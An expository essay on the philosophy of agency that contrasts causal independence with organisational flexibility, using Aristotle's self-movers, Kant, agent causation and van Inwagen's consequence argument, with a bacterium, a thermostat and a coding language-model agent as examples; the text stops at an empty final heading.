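# Two conceptions of agency: causal independence and organisational flexibility

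## What the two conceptions claim

Agency is the capacity to act. Someone who jumps into a river exercises this capacity, unlike someone who slips on the bank and falls in. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about what the capacity consists in and which things have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, in a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because anything that enters into a causal relation acts on something else, as acid acts on metal. Almost nobody who argues about agency uses the word in that sense.

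Much of the argument draws on two older ideas of agency. According to the first, an agent is a source of action that nothing outside it sets in motion. What matters here is causal independence, and the main example is Aristotle's unmoved mover, which moves other things while nothing moves it. According to the second, an agent is a system organised so that it can change how it interacts with its surroundings to serve its goals. What matters is this organisational flexibility, and an agent may have as many prior causes as anything else in nature.

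### Four cases

Pacherie (2012), in *Action*, a survey of the philosophy and neuroscience of action, starts with the example of a person's arm going up. It might go up because of a muscle spasm, because somebody pulls a string attached to the wrist, or because the person raises it. An onlooker might see the same movement each time. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the arm's going up from the person's raising it, and many theories of action try to name the remainder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reject the subtraction because they doubt that an action divides into a bodily movement and something added to it.

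A bacterium swims in short runs and tumbles between them into a new, random direction. It tumbles sooner if the sugar concentration falls during a run, so over many runs it drifts towards water with more sugar. It has no nervous system, and chemistry accounts for each step.

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value, turning the heating on when the room falls below that value and off when it has warmed. Pacherie describes the general design, a homeostatic device, in which a mismatch between a fixed reference value and the current value starts the process. She notes that even this simple mechanism contains some stored representation of the value it maintains.

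A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change things and it receives the results. Someone might give such an agent a bug report for a piece of software. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, gets an error message and edits again. It may take different steps from those it took on the same bug an hour earlier.

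### The agent as a source

On the first conception, an action begins with the agent, and its causes do not run back through the agent to earlier events. Evidence of agency on this view is therefore evidence that the agent could have acted differently even with everything beforehand exactly as it was. For example, a person who raised an arm could have kept it down.

This conception is called "rationalist" because its defenders have often located the source of action in reason. Immanuel Kant held that a rational being can start a series of events spontaneously, for a reason it recognises, and that reason lies outside the chain of natural causes. The label fits some versions of the conception badly. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) holds that agents are the sources of their own movements, but she extends the claim to many animals and rejects "noumenal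 selves and supernatural unmoved movers" (a noumenal self, in Kant, is a self outside the world of space and time).

The older distinction between efficient and final causes helps to show what a reason does in such an account. An efficient cause brings a change about, as the contraction of muscles lifts the arm. A final cause is what the change is for, such as stopping a bus. The Spanish scholastic Francisco Suárez held that reasons and goals move the agent as final causes. Thomas Hobbes rejected this. "Moved not by an efficient, is nonsense," he complained, in a line quoted in *Philosophy of Action from Suarez to Anscombe*, a book review in Metapsychology. He held that all power is efficient power, and that imagining the enjoyment of some object, together with a way to get it, causes a motivated action. On his view, an agent who acts for reasons is still a link in a chain of efficient causes.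 If Suárez was right, the agent need not be, because a reason can move someone without being an efficient cause.

### The agent as a flexible organisation

Defenders of the second conception look for evidence that a system persistently reaches an end despite disturbance, takes different routes when circumstances differ, and does so because of its own organisation. Hooker's *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order* uses the example of a candle flame, which partly sustains itself by melting and heating its own fuel and drawing in fresh oxygen as warm air rises. But if the flame dies down, it does nothing to bring itself more wax or air, whereas a hungry animal searches for food. A single cell also takes in chemicals, rebuilds its parts from them and swims towards more, so Hooker counts it as an elementary agent. Much of this literature ties agency to biological autonomy, the organisation by which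 a living system keeps rebuilding itself.

The view is a form of naturalism because it requires an explanation of agency in terms of processes that belong to the same causal order as everything else. Hooker calls any capacity without such a grounding "non-natural magic." Naturalists differ over what else to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a minimal version that avoids any appeal to irreducible goals. Biologically minded naturalists argue that they can still speak of a bacterium's goals by explaining how an organisation gives rise to them. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes two tests for such an account, which should locate agency among causes and show that the concept is indispensable to explanation. The second test matters because a biologist could accept every fact about the swimming cell and still see no use for the word "agency". According to the John Templeton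 Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023), that is the predominant attitude in modern biology.

Naturalists disagree about how much flexibility agency requires. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, count the bacterium as an agent if its swimming depends on its metabolism. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) seems to set a higher bar, the ability to model how one's possible actions would turn out, and also allows artificial systems to qualify. For Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, agency comes in degrees that depend on the number and depth of the hierarchical structures inside the agent. A thermostat would rank near the bottom of any scale of flexibility, since it responds to every disturbance with the same switch. The language-model agent varies its behaviour much more, but whether that is enough depends on what else one thinks agency requires.

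### Four senses of independence

"Independent" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about whether agents are independent often have different ones in mind.

Causal independence can mean that an action has no prior cause. This is the most demanding sense, and it conflicts with determinism, the thesis that a complete statement of the facts at any one time, together with the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens afterwards. In a weaker sense, earlier events influence the action without settling it. Steward holds this weaker view, arguing that however strong someone's desires and however firm the decision, the agent still has to act, and only the acting settles what happens. This too conflicts with determinism. Babcock and McShea argue instead that determinism would not undermine agency at all.

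Independence can also mean moving from within. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace this idea to Aristotle's account of self-movement, which is movement that originates in the agent. A string tied to the wrist fails this requirement. The bacterium meets it because its own metabolism powers the swimming, although each step of that metabolism has a cause. So a movement can originate in the agent and still have prior causes. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that an agent initiates its actions, but they disagree about whether causation by states inside the agent is enough for initiation.

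Even the inner source is hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent need not supply the energy for its movement. Wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird, but the bird still controls where it goes by making small adjustments to its wings. They settle on a weaker condition, that an agent repeatedly adjusts the terms of its exchange with its surroundings. An inner source is also not sufficient for agency, since the tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's own body and nobody counts them as the patient's actions.

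A third sense is statistical, meaning that the system's behaviour cannot be predicted from its environment. This can be measured, and some researchers look for agency by checking whether changes inside a system come before changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues are doubtful here too. Someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives from it differ physically for only a split second before gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so a measure averaged over the whole drop would probably miss the difference that matters.

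How independent a system is of its environment also depends on what one is trying to predict. Hooker claims that the purpose of a mind is to keep the organism's autonomy uncorrelated with the conditions around it. To do that, the organism's behaviour usually has to track those conditions closely. The thermostat is a simpler example. It runs the heating longer on colder nights, so the heating depends heavily on the weather but the room's temperature hardly does. In any case, behaviour that can't be predicted from the environment isn't enough for agency, since the moment at which a radioactive atom decays doesn't depend on the weather either, and the atom is not acting.

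Finally, independence can mean having goals of one's own. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, as Barandiaran and colleagues remark, but a bacterium can fail to find food, which affects whether it survives. They take this to show that the standard of success comes from the bacterium's own organisation. A thermostat can also fail, but by a standard set by whoever turned the dial. The language-model agent got its task from a user and its general dispositions from training, so it is at least hard to say that its goals are its own.

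Much of the dispute depends on which of these senses is meant. A chemist who says that the bacterium is not independent, because its receptors respond to sugar, does not contradict a biologist who says that it is, because it swims for its own benefit. The real disagreement is about whether agency requires an action to have no prior cause, or none that settles the outcome. Rationalists tend to think that a system that is independent only in the other three senses merely appears to be an agent. Naturalists drop the requirement and try to explain agency using the other three senses. This also allows agency to come in degrees, because a system can have more or less control over its movements, whereas an event with only a slight prior cause still has one.

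### The standard view of action

Philosophers of action have mostly worked with a third account, which starts from human beings who do things on purpose. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson laid its groundwork. Both explained action through intentional action, which they tied closely to acting for a reason. A person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both things, because the same event is intentional under the description "turning on the light". Davidson added a causal theory, which Anscombe rejected. On his theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. In the simplest version, those states are a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it, which is recognisably the same pair as Hobbes's imagined enjoyment and way to get it. For example, a person wants the bus to stop and believes that raising an arm will stop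 it, and this desire and belief cause the arm to rise.

Davidson's best argument for including causes in explanations of action starts from the fact that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. Someone may visit an aunt who is both lonely and rich, and visit because she is lonely. Davidson argued that this reason counts as the one the visitor acted on because it helped cause the visit and the other did not, and he challenged his opponents to find a better answer. His answer made explanation by goals a kind of causal explanation or, in the terms of the older debate, made final causes work through efficient ones. As Pacherie observes, this opened the way to a naturalistic study of action.

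All the causation in this theory is event causation, the causation of one event by an earlier event, so the theory is compatible with determinism. The difficulty is explaining what it means for a mental state to cause a movement "in the right way". Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. His mental state caused the movement, but he did not let go of the rope in the sense that would make him a murderer. Steward suspects that nobody can spell out "the right way" except by saying that the agent was the source of the movement, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

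Hooker, a thoroughgoing naturalist, shares her view that the agent has gone missing, and complains that modern thinkers treat the agent as "a mere causal arena" through which chains of causes run. Rationalists and biological naturalists thus share an objection to the standard theory, though they want to replace it with very different things. In the theory's defence, Alfred Mele sensibly replies that the agent is simply the human being who acts, and that a theory of what happens when human beings act intentionally does not eliminate them. One can accept this and still ask what makes something the right sort of being to count as an agent, a question that becomes pressing outside the human case.

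The standard view has little to offer in the case of a bacterium, which has no beliefs or desires in any ordinary sense. Davidson went further and restricted such attitudes to creatures with language, which leaves out dogs and infants. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

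The theory has trouble even with human action. Pacherie's earlier survey uses John Searle's example of sitting in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly getting up and starting to pace. The pacing is something he does, yet no prior desire and belief prompted it. Defenders of the theory have answered by adding intentions that form on the spot and guide the movement as it happens. This may account for Searle's pacing, but it doesn't help with the bacterium, because such an intention is still a mental state with a content.

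Fulda (2017) argues in *Natural Agency* that bacteria are agents without being cognitive agents. If agency presupposed cognition, bacteria would have to be either mere automata or creatures with full-blown minds. They adapt too well to count as mere machines, but they lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. A defender of the standard theory can agree with Fulda, provided the theory is meant to describe only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. This seems the most reasonable way to read the theory, but it means that the theory cannot be used to test whether something is an agent at all.

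For the two artificial cases, the answer then depends on when it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett holds that it is right when doing so helps to predict behaviour, and on his view there is no obvious reason to deny that the language-model agent wants the tests to pass. Most defenders of the standard theory also require inner states that really represent the end and the means, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have these. The thermostat illustrates why they require more than prediction. Few people believe that it wants the room at twenty degrees, even though ascribing that desire predicts its behaviour almost perfectly.

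## Aristotle on self-movers and the unmoved mover

The idea that an agent is a source of motion goes back at least to Plato, who held that a soul moves itself and that other motion comes from souls. In the *Phaedrus* (245c–e), Socrates uses this idea to argue that the soul is immortal. A living thing that gets its motion from elsewhere can lose it and die, but something that moves itself cannot lose its motion, because it never parts from itself. It is also the source of motion for other things, and a source cannot have come into being, since whatever comes into being does so from some source. A self-mover also cannot perish, because the whole heaven would then stop and nothing could start it again. Socrates concludes that what moves itself must be soul, because the bodies that have souls are those whose motion comes from within.

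In Book X of the *Laws*, Plato uses the idea of self-motion to argue against people who think that fire, water, earth and air came first and that soul arose later. The main speaker, a visitor from Athens, asks his companions to imagine that everything in the universe stood still. He argues that the first motion to arise would have to cause itself, since nothing else would be moving to cause it. He defines soul as the motion that can move itself. The motions he credits to soul include wishing and deliberating, so Plato's self-mover is recognisably an agent.

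### The argument of *Physics* VIII

Plato and other early thinkers assumed that nothing can move something else unless it is itself in motion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains, Aristotle could not apply this assumption to the soul. He thought of a soul as a living body's set of vital functions, such as perceiving, and a function has no size and cannot travel. In *Physics* VIII, he accepts that animals move themselves but denies that anything is its own mover in Plato's strict sense.

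Book VIII is mainly about whether motion ever began, where "motion" covers changes of quality and size as well as of place. Aristotle thinks it never did. One thing moves another only when both are in the right condition and close enough together. If they were once at rest, some earlier change must have brought them into that condition, so there was a change before any supposed first change. He also objects that Anaxagoras, who believed everything lay at rest for an infinite time until Mind set it moving, cannot explain why motion started when it did and not earlier.

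The argument for an unmoved mover begins with the claim that everything in motion is moved by something. This is obvious for a stone that somebody throws upwards and fairly clear for animals, where the only difficulty is to tell which part does the moving. The hardest case is a stone that falls or a flame that rises, since nothing seems to push it. Aristotle denies that such things move themselves, because anything that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk, and fire has no power to stop or go down. He says the flame is moved by whatever made it light in the first place, or by whatever removed an obstacle, much as someone who pulls away a pillar brings down a roof. Physicists since Newton have rejected the general claim, because a body in steady motion keeps going with nothing to move it. But the rest of the argument concerns how something could be the source of its own motion,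 and that question doesn't depend on Aristotle's physics of stones and flames.

Movers often form a series, as when a man moves his hand, the hand moves a stick, and the stick moves a stone. Aristotle argues that such a series cannot go back forever, because the hand and the stick move things only while something else moves them. Without a first mover, none of the others would move anything. The hand, the stick and the stone all move at the same time, so the first mover is the one all the others depend on and need not come first in time. Aristotle can therefore hold that the series has a first member even though motion has no beginning.

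The first member either moves itself or does not move at all. If it moves itself, it cannot do so as a whole. A teacher has knowledge that the pupil lacks, so someone who was wholly both teacher and pupil in the same geometry lesson would both have and lack the same knowledge. Likewise, whatever heats something is already hot, while the thing it heats is not yet hot. A self-mover must therefore have one part that moves another. The two parts cannot move each other, because then neither would be first.

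Aristotle illustrates the result with a series in which A, itself unmoved, moves B, and B moves C. The whole ABC moves itself, and AB would still move itself without C, but B and C cannot move themselves without A. A self-mover therefore moves itself because it contains something unmoved, and the series ends in something unmoved either way.

On this account there are as many unmoved movers as there are animals, since each animal's soul is one. In chapter 6 Aristotle argues that because animals die, their souls cannot explain why motion continues forever without a break. Only something eternal can, and he prefers one such mover to several on grounds of economy. The eternal mover is also unmoved in a stricter sense than a soul. When an animal walks across a field, its soul moves incidentally because the animal carries it along, but the eternal mover does not move even incidentally.

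This conclusion was awkward for later Platonists who admired both Plato and Aristotle. In the fifth century AD, Proclus reached it himself in a handbook based on Aristotle's physics. *The Relationship of the Unmoved Mover and the Self-Mover*, a chapter on that handbook, starts from the puzzle of how Proclus could accept an unmoved origin of motion when Plato had plainly said that the origin is a self-moving soul.

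### How the unmoved mover moves things

In *Metaphysics* XII.7, Aristotle argues that objects of desire and thought cause motion while staying unmoved. A thing that pushes, by contrast, has to move along with what it pushes. Someone may cross a room to be near a sleeping person they love, who does nothing to bring this about. Similarly, he holds, the first mover moves the outermost sphere of the heavens by being loved, and that sphere moves other things. Aristotle had already argued in the *Physics* that the form a developing thing will take is a mover that does not move, because the form is the goal of the development.

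The first mover therefore works as a final cause. Readers have long disagreed about whether it is also an efficient cause. Aristotle never says that it is, but Simplicius, a commentator of the sixth century AD, argued that it is, and his teacher Ammonius had written a book defending the same view.

On either reading, the first mover is an odd model for an agent. Its only activity is thinking about its own thinking. It has nothing to deliberate about or choose between, since Aristotle says it cannot be otherwise than it is. It also never starts anything, because the motion it causes has always been going on.

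Aristotle argues in *Physics* VIII.6 that the unmoved mover must always cause the same motion, because it always stays the same itself. He explains why some things move at one time and rest at another by appealing to movers that are themselves in motion and whose relations to other things keep changing. So in his system, the varied behaviour that defenders of the organisational conception look for in an agent comes from movers that something else moves.

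### Animals that seem to start from rest

Animals provide the most obvious objection to the claim that motion never began. An animal lies completely still, then gets up and walks away, and nothing outside it seems to have moved it. An opponent might ask why motion could not start from nothing in the universe if it can do so in an animal.

In *Physics* VIII.2 Aristotle replies that the animal was never completely at rest. Some part of it is always in motion, and the animal's surroundings may cause that motion. He suggests that the surroundings produce many changes in the body, and that some of these move the intellect or the appetite, which then moves the whole animal. Even a sleeping animal, which perceives nothing, undergoes some change that eventually wakes it.

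In chapter 6, Aristotle notes that animals grow, shrink and breathe without making themselves do so, and he attributes these changes to the air and other things that enter the body. An animal sleeps while it digests its food, then wakes and moves once the food has spread through its body. Aristotle concludes that the movement first originates outside the animal, so strictly speaking animals do not originate even their own walking.

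These passages rule out an animal that starts to move without a prior cause. They are less clear about whether the prior causes determine what the animal does. Digestion might explain why a dog wakes when it does, but it hardly explains why the dog then goes to its water bowl and not to the door. Aristotle needs his account of desire to explain that.

### A thirsty animal

In *On the Soul* III.10, Aristotle applies the scheme of the *Physics* to animals. Something good for the animal that it could achieve causes motion without itself moving. Desire also moves the animal, but only because something has set desire in motion. In *Motion of Animals*, he groups perception and imagination with thought, and appetite and wish with desire, which lets him give one account of how people, deer and insects move.

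Suppose a deer has been grazing all morning in the sun, and the heat and dry grass have changed its body and made it thirsty. It then sees a stream. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the unmoved mover in such a case is, strictly speaking, the animal's perception of the thing it wants, and the external object moves the animal only through that perception. This seems right, since a deer that had just drunk could see the same stream and walk past. The thirsty deer finds the sight pleasant because water is good for it, and an animal's body naturally responds to what is good for it by pursuing it.

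The response is desire, which is partly a change of temperature. The deer's body warms around the heart, whereas the sight of a wolf would have chilled it. The warmth expands the *pneuma*, an air-like substance near the heart, and this expansion turns heat into mechanical force. The force works the tendons and presses on the joints, while the warmth also prepares the flesh around the joints for movement. All this happens almost at once, and the deer walks to the stream. It could not do so without firm ground to push against, which Aristotle illustrates with people walking on loose sand and mice trapped in pitch. *Animal and Celestial Motion*, an essay on these passages, draws the further conclusion that the sphere of the heavens cannot be a self-mover in the way an animal is.

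Aristotle compares the start of the movement to drawing a conclusion from premises. The animal needs to drink, and here is something to drink, so it drinks straight away. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "practical syllogism" states the necessary and sufficient conditions for triggering the movement, and the animal then moves if its desire is strong enough. Many readers have instead taken the syllogism as a picture of deliberation. If the encyclopedia's reading is correct, a deer that left the hill to drink probably could not have stayed there unless something beforehand had been different.

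Aristotle still distinguishes what the deer does from what happens in it. When a branch cracks and the deer's heart pounds, something outside has acted on its senses and part of its body has moved, just as when it saw the stream. But the pounding does not come from anything the deer wants. Aristotle describes such movements as merely passing through the animal's centre, whereas a voluntary movement starts there, because what the animal perceives has led it to want something. The walk to the stream can therefore originate in the deer even though the sun, the grass and the water all helped to cause it.

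### Voluntary action in the *Ethics*

Aristotle uses a similar idea of origin when he discusses praise and blame. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, an action is voluntary if its origin lies in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not move voluntarily, because the origin of his movement is outside him and he contributes nothing to it. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would rather keep it, but they act voluntarily at the time because the movement of their limbs originates in them. Animals and young children can also act voluntarily, but choice is narrower than voluntary action because it requires deliberation.

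In the same book Aristotle says that where it is up to us to act, it is also up to us not to act. This recalls his remark about walking in the *Physics*, and the two passages are probably the best evidence in his work for the view of agents as causally independent. But he doesn't say whether he means that the sailors might have kept the cargo even given exactly the same past, and he could equally mean that they would have kept it if they had wanted to.

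Aristotle's answer to an objection suggests that he wasn't thinking about independence from the past. The objection is that people pursue whatever appears good to them and have no control over how things appear. He replies that people are partly responsible for their characters, and so for how things appear to them. This reply traces the action back to earlier actions and habits, whereas we would expect a believer in uncaused action to say that the appearance doesn't settle what the person does.

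### How scholars reconcile the texts

The *Ethics* places the origin of an action in the agent, while the *Physics* traces an animal's movement to its food and surroundings. The modern debate about whether these claims are compatible goes back to David Furley's 1978 article "Self-Movers". As Morel (2024) recounts in the book review *Aristotle on Plato*, Furley tried to show that Aristotle could consistently hold both that animals are autonomous agents and that they depend on the first mover of the cosmos, on the conditions that keep them alive, and on the things they perceive and want. Morel adds that human beings raise the same problem, since they deliberate for themselves, but what they pursue depends on what they take to be good, and the good itself is not up to them.

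*Self-Motion* (Gill and Lennox 2017), a collection first published in 1994, reprints Furley's article and follows the question of self-motion through medieval and early modern philosophy. Its contributors ask whether there are any self-movers and what their self-motion would consist in. Sarah Waterlow had doubted that the idea could explain what Aristotle uses it to explain, writing that "self-motion simply cannot bear the explanatory burden". Her doubt is understandable, because if every self-mover contains an unmoved part and owes its movements to its surroundings, calling it a "self-mover" may add nothing to an explanation that already mentions both.

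Ferro (2022), in *Aristotle on Self-Motion*, argues that Aristotle gave up Plato's self-moving soul but continued to regard the animal as a whole as a self-mover. Several scholars think instead that his criticism of Plato led him to give up self-motion altogether. Ferro also stresses that Aristotle's animals alternate between movement and rest, whereas Plato's soul is always in motion. Morel finds Ferro's reading convincing but thinks it less original than Ferro does, since Furley had already defended a positive reading.

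Ferro's reading explains how an animal can be a self-mover without having a self-moving soul, but it must also explain why the stream and the morning's grass count as conditions of the deer's movement rather than its real source. The most promising answer comes from Aristotle's biology. The stream attracts only a creature that needs water and can perceive it, so a stone beside the deer doesn't move even though the same light from the stream reaches it. The stream's effect therefore depends on how the deer's body is organised and what that organisation preserves.

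McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, uses this biology to defend the modern causal theory of action. On his reading, the thesis that self-movement is bodily movement with an internal cause goes back to *Ethics* III, which makes Aristotle an ancestor of that theory. But a desire is only one part of an animal, and it is not obvious why a movement caused by a part should count as the whole animal's doing. McAdam compares the animal to a football team, which scores when a player carries the ball into the end zone, because the rules give the players roles within the team. Desire has a comparable role, since its function is to track what is good for the animal and move the animal towards it. The comparison works only if nature can assign functions as the rules of football do, and critics of Aristotle's biology would dispute that.

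### How far Aristotle supports causal independence

Aristotle gives little support to the conception of agency as causal independence, even though it takes his unmoved mover as its emblem. He holds that every animal has an unmoved mover inside it, but "unmoved" here means that the soul does not itself undergo motion. Its activity can still have a cause. A deer sees a stream because the stream has come into view, and its seeing is still the unmoved mover of its walk. The first mover of the cosmos does depend on nothing else, but it does nothing that resembles an action. The twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm described human agents as prime movers unmoved, applying Aristotle's phrase to beings that Aristotle had described quite differently.

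Plato's soul would be a better emblem, since it starts its own motion, owes that motion to nothing else, and deliberates. Ferro lists the strong causal autonomy of self-movers among the Platonic assumptions Aristotle was reacting to. Aristotle kept an inner source of movement and a standard of success that comes from the animal's own nature. Modern accounts of organisms try to explain both without his physics. Aristotle may still agree with the rationalists that an agent has the power to act or to refrain, but his texts leave open whether anyone could use that power differently given the same past.

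## The agent as an uncaused source of action

Immanuel Kant gave human agents more independence than Aristotle had given any animal. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he sets out four "antinomies", pairs of opposed claims that both seem provable. The third is about freedom. Its thesis is that natural causes cannot be the only causes. Each natural cause is itself something that happened, so it needs an earlier cause, and the explanation is never complete. Some cause must therefore be able to begin a series of events by itself, a power Kant calls spontaneity. The antithesis is that nothing has this power, because an event that began this way would not follow from anything before it, and experience would lose its connected order.

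The argument for the thesis concerns the origin of the world, and Kant remarks that almost all the ancient schools accepted a prime mover for this reason. But he thinks that if one series of events can begin spontaneously, others can begin in the middle of the world's history. For example, if someone freely gets up from a chair, a new series begins. Other events come before this act in time, but they do not produce it.

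Kant tried to keep both the thesis and the antithesis. He held that natural causes determine the movement from the chair as an event in time, and that someone who knew them all could predict it. But he also held that events in time are only appearances, and that the person behind them can be their free source. When someone tells a malicious lie, we may trace it to a bad upbringing and company and still blame the liar as though he had begun the series himself. Most later defenders of the conception do without a self outside time. They place the new beginning in the natural world, so they must deny that natural causes determine it.

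Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of the same period, held this view in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He calls the power to produce an effect "active power" and holds that whoever has it can also leave it unused. McKay (2022) explains in *Is Agent Causation Possible?* that Reid regards free agents, not their motives, as the efficient causes of what they do. Reid compares a motive to advice, which may influence someone but leaves that person to act. He therefore agrees with Hobbes that an action has an efficient cause, but he thinks that cause is the agent, not a desire.

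The modern debate owes a great deal to Roderick Chisholm's lecture *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). Chisholm calls the causation of one event by another "transeunt" and the causation of an event by an agent "immanent". In an example he takes from Aristotle, a man moves his hand, which moves a stick, which moves a stone. Nerves and muscles move the hand, so the first event in the series is presumably in the man's brain. Chisholm holds that the man himself causes this brain event and that no other event does. The man need not know that he has a brain. Someone who picks up a staff also moves air particles and frees the blades of grass under it without noticing, and Chisholm thinks we cause brain events just as unwittingly.

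Chisholm concludes that nothing causes us to cause these events, so each of us has a prerogative "which some would attribute only to God". He then has to explain how the man's causing the brain event differs from the event's simply happening, since the man doesn't cause it by doing something else. He answers that the man caused the event in one case and not in the other. He adds that nobody can say anything more informative about how one event's causing another differs from its merely coming first. The comparison isn't exact, because we can often test whether one event causes another by seeing what happens without it, but the man is there whether or not the brain event occurs.

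### What agent causation requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the conditions that agent-causal theories place on a free decision:

1. The agent causes the decision, or some event within it.
2. The agent is a substance (a thing that persists through time, as opposed to an event), and the agent's causing does not consist in causation by events, such as the agent's noticing a reason.
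3. No prior events determine the event that the agent causes, and none determine the agent's causing of it.

Most philosophers treat talk of substances as causes as shorthand for causation by events. On this view, "the sun causes sunburn" means that events such as radiation striking the skin cause it. The second condition rules out explaining an agent's causation in this way. On these theories, the agent is an uncaused cause because a substance cannot be an effect. Events involving the agent can still have causes, as a person's birth does, and the decision is caused by the agent.

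Some philosophers go further and hold that a free action need have no cause of any kind. Carl Ginet thinks the feeling of directly making something happen marks an event as a basic action. But a scientist could presumably produce an event with this feeling by stimulating someone's brain, and it would hardly be that person's action. Agent causation has the advantage of explaining why it isn't, since the scientist brought the event about, not the person.

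### The argument from the remote past

The best-known argument that free agents must be independent of the past is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. In an informal version, it runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before anyone was born, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that anyone does.
2. Nobody can do anything about the state of the world before anyone was born.
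3. Nobody can do anything about the laws of nature.
4. If nobody can do anything about certain facts, nobody can do anything about what those facts together entail.
5. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody can do anything about what anyone does.

In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen gives the example of a prisoner who is going to stay in prison. If her world is deterministic, only one future is consistent with its past and laws. She would be able to escape only if she could bring about a different future.

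Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to the fourth premise in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, so in one sense nobody could do anything about the fact that it didn't land heads. The same goes for tails. But somebody could have done something about the fact that it landed neither way, by tossing it.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, gives a version that does not need this premise. He considers every possible world that might be actual if someone did something they are able to do. He assumes that each of these worlds has the same laws as ours and has at some moment been in the same state as ours. If our world is deterministic, then by definition no other world meets both conditions. The only such world is therefore our own, and nobody is able to do anything they don't in fact do.

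Compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both exist, have questioned each of these assumptions. David Lewis rejected the one about laws. He argued that if he had raised his hand in a deterministic world, some law would have been broken slightly beforehand. But he denied that this gives him the power to break laws, because raising his hand would not have caused the breach. Hausmann (2018), in *Some Free Thinking about 'Thinking about Free Will'*, suspects that the flaw lies in the assumption that the past is fixed. Van Inwagen doesn't expect to convert people who reject that assumption, and wants only to explain why some of his allies find it self-evident.

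Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of the conception. It is directed at determinism, so it allows an act to have causes from before the agent's birth, provided that they leave another act possible. It also doesn't mention agents as causes. Van Inwagen thinks that "free will" once meant just the ability to take either of two courses while deciding between them. He compares adding that the source must lie in the agent to adding a requirement to locomotion besides a change of place.

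### The argument from authorship

Chisholm gets from the open future to the agent by eliminating the alternatives. He asks what must be true if a man who shot someone is responsible for the shooting. His argument can take this form:

1. A person is the author of an act only if the person had the power to perform it and the power not to.
2. If events outside the person's power caused every event in the act, the person had no power not to perform it.
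3. If an event essential to the act had no cause at all, it came out of the blue, and nobody was the author of the act.
4. If something other than an event caused an event in the act, it can only have been the agent.
5. Therefore, a person is the author of an act only if the person causes some event in it that no other event causes.

The second premise covers causes inside the person as well as outside. Chisholm compares a weak-willed man who gives in to a flood of desire with a badly built dam that breaks in a real flood. If the man was responsible for having the desire, he must have been able to avoid acquiring it at some earlier time, and the same question arises about what he did then.

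G. E. Moore and others had tried to block this premise by analysing "he could have done otherwise" as "if he had chosen otherwise, he would have done otherwise". A determinist can accept the second statement. Chisholm replies that the second statement may be true of a murderer who could not have chosen otherwise, and who therefore could not have done otherwise. This reply is convincing against Moore's analysis, though a compatibilist might find a better analysis.

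The more serious gap is that Chisholm treats a cause as something that makes its effect inevitable, which leaves out the possibility that earlier events cause the act without determining it. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame suggest adding an argument against this possibility. The usual argument is that if a man's greed and his scruples each have some chance of producing his decision, and nothing else is involved, which one does is a matter of luck. Agent causation is supposed to remove the luck by having the man himself settle the matter.

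### Why an agent acts when it does

Suppose someone sits reading from eleven o'clock and gets up at noon. If the cause of getting up is the person, and not any event in the person, then the cause was already present at half past eleven, while the person was still reading. C. D. Broad asked how a cause to which the notion of a date doesn't apply could determine an event to happen at a certain date. Aristotle made a similar complaint about Anaxagoras's Mind. Ginet adds that the agent alone can't explain why one sort of event happens and not another.

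Timothy O'Connor, a leading defender of agent causation, replies that this is a demand for a contrastive explanation, an explanation of why an act happened at noon and not at some other time. Anyone who thinks free acts are undetermined, including Ginet, must sometimes do without such explanations. Baron-Schmitt, in *Thing Causation*, likewise points out that Broad's argument could at most rule out deterministic causation by things alone. This is probably the best reply, and it leaves the original conception intact. But it means accepting that nothing may explain why the reader got up at noon and not a minute later.

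Baron-Schmitt also has a reply that would work for deterministic causes. The cause of an event can be different from the fact that accounts for its timing. If Quinn shoves someone, Quinn is the cause of the fall, and the fact that Quinn shoved at a certain moment accounts for the fall's timing. Chisholm can't easily use this reply, since on his view the agent does nothing at noon to cause the first brain event.

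McKay accepts O'Connor's answer to Broad but thinks a related objection succeeds. A cause must at least partly explain its effect. If the agent's desires, position or state of mind explain the act, then an event explains it, because McKay counts a thing's having a property as an event. Without these properties, only the agent's existence is left, and that explains nothing. The objection is strong against a bare agent, but it is less clearly a problem for a theory on which the agent is the cause and the agent's properties explain why it had that effect. Baron-Schmitt separates causes from explanatory facts in this way.

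Randolph Clarke offers a different solution, in which the agent and the agent's reasons together cause a free act. The reader remembers an appointment just before noon, which helps to explain the timing.

### Replaying the same moment

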